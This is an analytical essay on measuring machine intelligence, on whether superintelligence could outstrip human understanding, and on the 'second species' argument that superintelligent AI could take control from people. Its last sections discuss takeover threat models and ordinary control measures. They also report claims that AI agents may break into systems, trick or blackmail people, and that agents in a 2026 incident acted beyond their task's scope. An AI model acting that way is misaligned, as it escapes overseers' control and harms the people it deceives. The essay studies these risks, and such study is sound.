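Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

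The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives a history of what has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of chess or a coin-guessing game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
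- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment in the total. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but examiners treat 10 as the intelligent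 answer.

Under these weights, Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher. Legg and Hutter consider this correct because they want to measure generality, but it shows how much universal intelligence can differ from what most people would find impressive.

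No program can compute K exactly for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test from the measure is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to relate intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

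*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter himself, contains the most damaging result. It proves, for a closely related version of the measure, that the choice of programming language, or "reference machine" in theoretical terms, can overturn the ranking. The length of the shortest program depends on this choice. That seemed harmless in 2007, because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. But the bits appear in an exponent, so ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

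In one of their examples, an agent's first action determines whether it gets the highest reward forever or no reward ever again. With a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a weight of 0.999. Every agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. Similar constructions let an agent that does nothing come arbitrarily close to the top score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the test's reference machine, can come arbitrarily close to the bottom when it uses a different one.

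These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that they should count as unnatural. The existence of such machines does not show that a thermostat is as intelligent as a physicist. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translation to and from some accepted machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine. A sensible choice would probably give sensible rankings, but they would depend on the chooser's judgment, and the mathematics would not settle a dispute between two people who chose differently.

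### Two tasks and two weightings

The same problem arises with only two tasks, for example if a machine is better at one and a person at the other.

| | Task A | Task B | A counts 0.7, B counts 0.3 | A counts 0.3, B counts 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Person | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The machine leads if task A counts for more than 4/7 of the total, and the person leads if it counts for less. The last two columns weight the tasks differently, but the machine and the person are the same in both.

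Counting all tasks equally is still a choice about how to weight them. With equal weights, the person leads by 0.70 to 0.65. But if the examiners split task A into two similar tests, and both contestants score the same on each as they did on A, the machine leads by 0.73 to 0.67 across the three equally weighted tests. So the ranking can depend on how finely someone divides the tasks, and there is no agreed way to divide all mental work.

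Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the general version of this argument. They imagine a full list of cognitive tasks, a weight for each, and a formula that turns a system's results into a score, such as 3.56. Some other formula, about equally plausible, will always give a very different score. They conclude that general intelligence can't be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. That seems right for minds with different strengths, but it doesn't follow that no mind can rank above another.

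### Dominance

Suppose the machine improves at task B and now scores 0.9 on task A and 0.85 on task B, against the person's 0.6 and 0.8. The machine then leads under every weighting. This is called dominance, which means doing at least as well on every task and better on some. Changing the weights could put the person ahead only if the person did better on at least one task, and here the person does better on neither.

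Ranking minds by dominance requires only a judgment of who did better on each task. It doesn't require a common unit or a way to weigh chess against diplomacy. But it leaves many pairs unranked, including the machine and the person in the table.

Someone could still object that the dominated party always wins at some task, and in a sense this is provably true. Leike and Hutter show that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, their actions diverge at some point, and one can describe an environment that leads up to that point, then rewards either agent's choice forever and gives the other nothing. By this standard, even a brilliant machine could not dominate an agent that acted at random.

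Bostrom's definition requires a large lead in virtually all domains "of interest" rather than strict dominance, so it excludes environments invented just to reward a particular mistake. Bostrom notes that people do not strictly dominate bats, because bats interpret sonar better, but most of us would still be willing to call people more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that such judgments favour the things humans are good at. That is a fair complaint about a supposedly neutral scale of intelligence, but it has less force when the subject is human standing, because then the activities people care about are the relevant ones.

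The word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows some exceptions, so a superintelligence might not outperform people at everything. But the exceptions would need a lot of weight to change the overall ranking. If a machine scores 0.9 and a person 0.5 on 99 of 100 tasks, and the person scores 1 and the machine 0 on the last, the person comes out ahead only if the last task counts for more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the total. Someone might sincerely think one activity matters that much, and the definition doesn't rule that out. For most purposes, though, the definition avoids the weighting problem, because almost any reasonable set of weights would rank the machine higher.

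### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly draws a much stronger conclusion from the variety of minds: intelligence "is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept" (Kelly, 2017). *The AI Cargo Cult* criticises Bostrom for graphing intelligence along a single dimension, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, as if it were loudness in decibels.

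Kelly's claim that intelligence is not a single dimension is well supported, but it does not follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The phrase has a clear meaning for a machine that does better than humans at every mental task people care about. Athletic ability also has many dimensions, yet a decathlete who beats another in all ten events is the better athlete over those events, however they are weighted. Kelly's objection is a good one for a machine that beats people at some tasks and loses at others, because whether it is smarter may depend on how much weight each task gets.

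Kelly also claims that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs will not have them either, which would help his argument more. If every possible mind has to give up some abilities to gain others, perhaps no machine will ever lead in virtually all domains. But this is a claim about what engineers can build, so it has to be settled with evidence about machines, not by the number of dimensions intelligence has.

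### Uneven machines

The uneven abilities of existing AI systems give that claim some support. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call these systems "strange intelligence" because they combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that rarely occur in people. Their account builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant systems", which far exceed people in some respects and fail at things most adults find basic. Even within a single field, a system may show remarkable insight and then make an error that few people would.

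This makes single results hard to interpret. When an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, critics sometimes conclude that it has no real intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and that a mind immune to them might find those mistakes just as foolish. They are equally critical of enthusiasts who infer broad ability from one excellent result. Someone who had seen only the 2026 mathematics results would not have guessed how badly language models did at directing a robot to do laundry.

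They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different architecture, and that savant-like systems are much more likely than a general superintelligence. Their argument for this is less convincing. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a machine's abilities to be uneven, but uneven abilities can still exceed human ones on every task. A machine that scores 0.99 on one task and 0.81 on another is more uneven than a person who scores 0.7 and 0.8, but it still outscores that person on both.

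People therefore keep an advantage only if machines stay below the human level on the tasks they do worst. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as current weaknesses. Some weaknesses have proved temporary or partly a result of the test conditions, as poor scores on ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles did within months. Others have lasted much longer, and robotic grasping is still a weakness.

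## Whether a superintelligence could think what people cannot understand

A test score records whether a mind succeeded at a task, but not whether those it outperformed could understand how. A club chess player who loses to a grandmaster can usually see afterwards which moves decided the game, but an ant whose nest lies in the path of a new road could not understand why the road is being built, even if someone tried to explain. Some writers think people would be to a superintelligence roughly what ants are to people. Others think a superintelligence would have the same kinds of thoughts as people, only faster and in greater numbers, so people could understand any of them given enough time.

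### Thinking faster

The easiest superintelligence to imagine is a human mind that runs faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as a particular brain does. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he supposes that such an emulation runs 10,000 or even a million times faster than a biological brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it would complete a five-year course of study (about 43,800 hours) in about 4.4 hours.

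| Human thinking time | At 10,000 times the speed | At 1,000,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (reading a book) | 3.6 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 years (a course of study) | 4.4 hours | 2.6 minutes |
| 50 years (a long career) | 1.8 days | 26 minutes |
| 1,000 years | 37 days | 8.8 hours |

The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Bostrom imagines it watching a dropped teacup fall "over the course of several hours", but a fall of 80 centimetres takes 0.4 seconds, which would feel like just over an hour at 10,000 times the speed. The delay matters more in a laboratory. If a bacterial culture takes twelve hours to grow, the wait would feel like nearly 14 years to the emulation. So the figures in the table apply to pure thought, and a fast mind would gain much less wherever it had to wait for experiments or people.

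Adding minds has a different effect from adding speed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one person at normal speed.

Neither change puts any particular thought beyond people. A person could learn in five years whatever the emulation learns in 4.4 hours. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, which suggests that any gap in kind has to come from something other than speed.

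### A different quality of mind

Bostrom's quality superintelligence would have mental abilities that all humans lack. He explains the idea by comparison with other animals. Chimpanzees and dolphins lack complex structured language, make only simple tools or none, and have little capacity for long-term planning or abstract reasoning. More time or greater numbers would not make up for this. Bostrom also compares the human position to that of people who lack one specific ability, such as those who cannot recognise a simple tune although their hearing and general intelligence are normal.

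The comparison makes such abilities conceivable but does not show that they are possible, and nobody can say what they would be. Language lets people state a general rule, criticise it and teach it to someone who would never have thought of it. Some further ability might extend a mind's range as much again. Alternatively, a mind that can already state and criticise any idea may have no further ability of that kind to gain, and could improve only in speed and memory.

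Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence 5* that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each does well, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could build the others. This shared reach applies to getting tasks done and does not extend to understanding. People who built a quality superintelligence would have indirectly solved the problems it solved, but they might still have no idea how the solutions worked.

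### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks people have already taken the last step. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls them "universal explainers", who can explain anything that can be explained at all. Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, asked him why he expects no machine to be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Combined with the book, his answer comes to roughly this:

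1. Computation is universal. A brain can run any program that any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can overcome those limits. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. Understanding requires no special ingredient. If some part of the brain produces mathematical insight, or love, an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job.
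4. People can create new explanations by guessing and criticising, and this ability has no built-in boundary.
5. So people can understand whatever any other mind can explain, given enough time and memory.

The first premise is close to standard computer science. In *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor points out that a strictly universal machine has unlimited memory, which no person has. Deutsch already makes an exception for memory, so this objection is weak until he has to explain where the extra memory comes from.

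A more serious difficulty is that someone can run a program without understanding what it does. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* gives the example of the Ackermann function, a short rule whose values grow extremely fast. With the inputs 4 and 2, the answer has 19,729 digits. Given unlimited paper and time, a person could follow the rule for 5 and 5 and learn almost nothing from the result. A student can also understand why the values grow so fast without computing any of the large ones. Understanding seems to involve relating an idea to others, seeing what would change it and using it elsewhere. Perhaps all of this is computation too, as the third premise implies, but then it is a particular program, and a brain that can run programs in general does not necessarily have that one.

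A laptop can run tax software once somebody installs it, but nobody can install a program in a human brain. People have to learn using whatever means of forming ideas they already have, and those means might have limits even if the brain's hardware does not.

Deutsch tells Patel that an ape could probably run a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes satisfy the first premise as well as people do, yet no ape understands quantum mechanics. A superintelligence might see people the same way, as having adequate hardware but needing extensive rewriting before they could follow it. Deutsch therefore has to rely on the fourth premise, that the human program, unlike the ape's, needs no rewriting.

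Patel tests this premise by citing a survey that put 21 to 24% of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where they could not total a bank deposit slip, and asking whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answers that such a large group cannot have defective hardware. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel then cites studies of identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that some unmeasured feature of their upbringing could explain the correlation.

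Twin studies examine differences in test scores, so they do not show that anyone has a limit on what they can understand. But if Deutsch can attribute every failure to understand to motivation or culture, it is hard to see what failure would count as evidence against his view.

### What "in principle" is worth

Even if the whole argument is sound, people have limited time and memory. Someone who studies 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 50 years puts in 100,000 hours. A mind at 10,000 times human speed does that much thinking in ten hours, so by the next morning it might have worked out more than the student will ever have time to learn. People would do better than this comparison suggests, because an explanation is usually much shorter than the search that led to it. For example, schoolchildren now learn the basics of calculus in a year, although mathematicians took centuries to arrive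 at it.

Working memory may be a harder limit. A common estimate in psychology is that adults can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. Writing things down helps, and Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. Experts also learn to treat many items as one, as a chess player sees a castled king rather than five pieces. But if an explanation had fifty parts that each made sense only in light of the others, and nobody found a way to group them, a person could write it out and check every line without ever seeing why it worked. The limit on how much people can hold in mind would then have much the same effect as being unable to think certain kinds of thoughts.

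Deutsch's remedy is to extend the brain. Patel doubts that this would be easy, and nobody can do it now. A contributor to *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* accepts that a future version of himself with seamless additions to his brain might come to understand anything. But that future self could not explain it to him, any more than he could explain semiconductor physics to his kindergarten self. So the argument gives some reason to think that people could have successors who kept up with a superintelligence, but much less reassurance to people with the brains they have now.

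### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that some truths are permanently out of human reach. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason why other minds could not grasp things that people cannot.

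McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. People know their own experiences through introspection, but they learn nothing about neurons that way. A surgeon can see a brain but cannot find an experience in it, however closely they look. McGinn concludes that neither introspection nor the senses can supply the concept that would connect the two. An obvious objection is that scientists often invent concepts that neither source supplies, such as that of the electron. McGinn answers that theories invented to explain physical observations only ever introduce more physical concepts. He may be right, but this claim is close to what he set out to prove. A few centuries of failure at one problem is also not strong evidence that nobody will ever solve it.

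In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, the equations would still be true, but nobody could think of them. Nagel suggests that all humans could be in a similar position with respect to other truths.

A nine-year-old whose development stopped at that age would be a good test of Deutsch's fourth premise, because she would certainly create explanations. She could work out why the toast burned and change her mind when someone pointed out that the dial was on low. But there would be a limit to what she could explain. Deutsch accepts that brain defects can impose such limits, and he could say that she has one. But people call her condition a defect because most adults can do more. If a superintelligence could do more than any adult, it would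 be unclear why everyone's limits should not also count as defects.

Nagel's comparison cannot show that the boundary exists for healthy adults. Nobody could give an example of a thought that no human being can have. But if a machine kept succeeding by a method that nobody managed to learn, that could at least be evidence of the boundary.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Chess is a good place to look for such a method, because engines have been far better than people for decades and AlphaZero learned without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and then teach them to grandmasters.

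They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, that is, a list of weights on the units of its neural network. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared its activity along the chosen line with its activity along worse ones, and looked for the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

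Here v is the concept, z⁺ₜ is the activity at step t of the line AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same step of a worse line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the chosen line as in the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, favours concepts that involve few units.

The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes two filters that the concepts then had to pass. A concept had to be new, meaning that it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system with no knowledge of the concept learned more quickly how to play the relevant positions after seeing examples.

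In one example, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board, although most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero's plan is slow and takes the pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

The pupils were four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first solved puzzles built around the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report that all four found more of AlphaZero's moves after the teaching, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

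If the puzzles were spread evenly over the three phases, each player faced only 12 to 16 in a phase, so the smallest gain was one more puzzle solved and the largest about five. With only four players, it is also hard to rule out that some of the improvement came from practice with unusual positions. Still, the players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans, which the scores alone could not show.

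The result is decent evidence that a machine can have ideas people lack and that people can learn some of them. It is much weaker evidence on whether people could learn all of them, because the second filter removed any concept that another program could not learn from examples. The removed concepts might well have included one that people could not understand. Schut and colleagues also found that the new concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual principles, so the gap between the machine's understanding and people's was probably not very large. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many ordinary human concepts inside the network, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. Two very different minds had apparently arrived at some of the same ideas, at least about a game with a small board and fixed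 rules.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

A person can be certain of a mathematical result without understanding it. Anyone can confirm by multiplication that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but the multiplication doesn't show how someone found those factors. One way to find them is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This identity explains the factors and suggests a method for factoring other numbers.

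The mathematical results that OpenAI announced in October 2026 and released as 722 manuscripts have made this difference a practical problem. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The speed and quantity are impressive, but a result produced quickly may still be easy to follow.

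Many of these papers are apparently not understandable, even to mathematicians. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so incomprehensible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Mathematicians can still use a theorem without understanding its proof. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, though he was not sure that anybody yet understood the proof.

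Lean code shows that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intend. For example, a computer would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no such primes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that the code also doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

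OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. If so, people who worked through the paper were studying an argument that the computer had never checked.

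Outside checking of the October collection has only begun. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and the construction behind two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more, which according to Mint had problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The Lean code covers about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The earlier figure, 127 of 372 solutions, is 34%, so either OpenAI has added code or the two counts define a result differently. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without Lean code contain errors, possibly serious ones.

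The table gives the position at the end of November 2026.

| Result | Available to outsiders | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October collection | 719 remaining manuscripts, with Lean code for about 42% of main results | Partial; experts have found errors, and most results without code await review |
| Special case of the Hodge conjecture (part of the collection) | Manuscript | Not yet checked, according to 72news.ru |
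| Navier–Stokes | Paper and Lean code | Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, but it does not match the paper |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Lean proof | Two organisations with expertise in Lean have endorsed it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics | An announcement; OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof | None published; five physicists advising on its release want to be convinced first |

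The collection includes claims about several other famous questions, including the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported in October that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims and the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

### Whether the unread proofs show a gap in kind

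These papers may be hard to follow because they are badly written or very long, rather than because they contain thoughts people cannot understand. When human authors write unreadable papers, the problem is usually the writing, and OpenAI had a person edit one of the most prominent manuscripts, on the Riemann zeta function, for readability. At five pages a day, the Yang–Mills proof would take about 230 days to read, and specialists have had less than two months with most of the released work. Mathematicians have known since 1976, when a computer worked through nearly 2,000 cases to prove the four colour theorem, that a proof can be too long to take in even if each step is ordinary.

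The number theorist Ana Caraiani called the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics because it uses structures that people had built, 72news.ru reports. If she is right, the proof is poor evidence of an alien kind of thought. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself posed some of the questions it answered, which is slight evidence the other way. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, since they were so specific or ran against what experts believed. But the mathematicians evidently understood the questions, even though they found them unexpected.

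The manuscripts mainly concern differences in the speed and amount of thinking, and they show that such differences can already leave experts relying on results they do not understand. The chess study bears more directly on differences in kind, because the researchers tried to teach people what the machine knew, and at least four exceptional people could partly close the gap. A stricter test would use ideas that a machine demonstrably relies on to succeed, including ideas that other programs fail to learn from examples. Able people would have years to learn these ideas from the best available teachers, and would have to apply them to new cases. If they kept failing, Deutsch could still say that they needed more time. McGinn's explanation would look better after enough failures, though it is hard to say how many would be enough.

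## From greater ability to greater power: gorillas and other comparisons

A gorilla cannot follow a dispute about logging permits, but the officials who issue the permits decide how much forest it has. People could be in a similar position with a superintelligence, which might determine what happens to them whether or not they could follow its reasoning. Many writers think it would, and most of them argue from what people have done to other animals.

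This worry is usually called the gorilla problem, a name Stuart Russell gave it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, Russell observes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to people, about ten million years ago, and asks how the gorillas feel about this. Bostrom had made the same comparison five years earlier. As the Oxford Martin School summarises it, the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and our fate would depend in the same way on the actions of a superintelligence.

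A species can depend on people without being destroyed by them. Mountain gorillas have increased since the 1980s, to just over 1,000, largely because people protected them. Other gorillas have declined because people hunted them and cleared their forests. People made the choices in both cases, so the comparison is mainly about power. Predicting catastrophe from it requires a further claim about what goals a superintelligent AI would have.

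### The argument in steps

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a careful version of the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle most kinds of mental work. Ngo calls his argument the "second species" argument because people might end up as the second most powerful species on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces it to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He admits that this version is far from airtight.

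Put together from Bostrom, Russell and Ngo, the longer version runs roughly like this:

1. People control what happens to other animals because they are more intelligent.
2. People could build machines that exceed them in intelligence by a large margin.
3. A margin that large would give the machines control over what happens to people.
4. So the human future would depend on what the machines aimed at.

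The argument for catastrophe adds two more steps:

5. Unless someone finds a way to prevent it, the machines would aim at things that conflict with what people want.
6. So people would probably lose the ability to create a future worth having.

The argument is a generalisation from one observed case in which a species far surpassed the others in intelligence, so the facts about animals do not entail anything about machines.

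Ngo divides the argument differently and states a premise that the list leaves out, that a machine must be an agent pursuing large goals over a long time to take control of the future. A machine that only answered questions and wanted nothing might be very useful or very dangerous, but the people who asked the questions would still be in charge. Ngo is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, then that autonomous AIs with the wrong goals would gain control, then that the goals would be wrong by default. He is least confident that the AIs will be agents of this kind. In each case he assumes that the earlier steps in the argument hold.

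Ngo attaches no numbers to this ranking, but the probability that all four claims are true drops quickly if each is uncertain. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 41%. At 60% each, the combined probability is about 13%, which is still a high chance of humanity losing its future.

### Whether intelligence gave people their position

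The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success mainly to culture, the skills and knowledge each generation learns from the last, and much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there and knew how to prepare a fern called nardoo safely. The explorers copied only part of the method and wasted away while eating plenty of nardoo. Henrich also cites experiments in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others.

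The timing supports him. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years ago, and for most of the time since then people were little threat to gorillas. Rifles, chainsaws and a population in the billions are recent. A forum post, *Limits to Learning*, describes why culture can achieve so much. When individuals copy one another's behaviour, some of what an animal has learned can survive its death. The post adds that culture has even changed human bodies, which became weaker as people came to rely on tools.

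Bostrom and Russell already accept much of this. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the human advantage in general intelligence "modest" and says that it compounded as each generation built on the achievements of its predecessors. In Carroll's podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell says that people inherit most of their plans, such as emigrating or getting a PhD, from their culture. He says that, in some sense, the intelligence isn't really in the individual human.

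The disagreement therefore matters mostly for how quickly machines could gain power. Even if people needed tens of thousands of years to turn a small mental advantage into dominance, machines might need less time because they would not have to start from nothing. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, and developers can copy whatever one program learns into a million others. Ngo lists copying and cultural learning among what could take machines well past people. The explorers' mistake with the nardoo suggests a limit, because a lot of useful knowledge has never been written down, but this seems more likely to delay machines than to stop them.

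Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports the economist Glen Weyl's view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, as a collective system. Human power over gorillas is similarly collective. One unarmed person in a forest has no power over a gorilla, but a whole society with roads, banks and guns does. By the same reasoning, a machine would have to outdo humanity working together before people were in the gorillas' position, although machines could work together too.

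Ngo himself gives another reason for caution. He says human success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence, and that people would have got nowhere without the drive. If he is right, the animal comparison is poor evidence about a clever machine that, unlike humans, does not want to expand.

### How large a margin, and in what

People did not need to be better than other animals at everything to gain power over them. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, and that this does not protect them. The evidence about memory is disputed, because people who practised one well-known version of the test did about as well as the chimpanzee. The point does not depend on memory, though, because gorillas are plainly stronger than people and that has not protected them either.

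Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar claim about machines in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that the intelligence his company produces is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that it only has to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to be very useful or very dangerous. So the second species argument doesn't need Bostrom's demanding definition of superintelligence, but it does need some account of which abilities are enough. Surpassing everyone at number theory alone would presumably give a machine little power, while surpassing everyone at strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers might be enough.

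This makes it risky to use the single word "intelligence" throughout the argument, because one step doesn't support the next if the word's meaning changes between them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum essay, criticizes Bostrom for not adopting a consistent concept of intelligence. In the comparison with animals, the word covers language, toolmaking and cooperation. In forecasts about AI, it often refers to scores on tests of mathematics and programming. When writers say that intelligence brings control, by "intelligence" they sometimes mean little more than the ability to get one's way.

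In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consistently use "intelligence" to mean the work of predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. Under this definition, it is almost a truism that a vastly more intelligent machine would prevail over people. But the definition also makes it harder to support the claim that people could build such a machine, because proving an old conjecture is only weak evidence of an ability to steer the world.

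### Whether intelligence turns into power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the step from intelligence to control. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that people became powerful through technology, without a matching increase in the intelligence of their brains. A program needs resources and access as well as intelligence. Somebody has to connect it to the bank account or the power station, and organisations are slow to do this where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as monitoring programs, adding automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access its task requires.

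Russell told Carroll that it is hard to find examples in nature of a less powerful species having power over a more powerful one, but this is nearly true by definition. The claim to test is whether a less *intelligent* party can have power over a more intelligent one, and within human societies this happens often. The best physicists seldom run the country, and a prisoner may be much cleverer than the guards. The usual reply is that the differences among people are tiny compared with the difference between people and gorillas. That may be so, but then the only evidence about large differences comes from comparisons with other species, which is where the argument began.

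Russell's better reply is that a machine would not need a body. He says Hitler changed the world with words, and software can already reach billions of people through the internet. Hitler also needed a party, an army and millions of people willing to act on what he said. Still, people usually get resources and permission they lack by asking, persuading, paying or deceiving someone who has them. If a machine were much better than people at this, its lack of resources would be temporary.

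A superintelligent AI could also gain access that nobody had granted. Pachocki writes that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. He expects some of them to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people into cooperating. He says that in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions outside the scope of their task. This is evidence against relying on permissions alone to limit what AI can do. However, breaking into computer systems falls far short of controlling a country, and defenders can use AI too. Pachocki considers this defensive use the strongest reason to continue training more capable models.

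The "flash crash" of 2010 supports both sides. By Russell's account, interactions between automated trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in some twenty minutes. None of the programs was intelligent in any interesting sense, but they could do so much damage because people had given them access to the market. Circuit breakers built into the market then allowed people to intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of safeguard.

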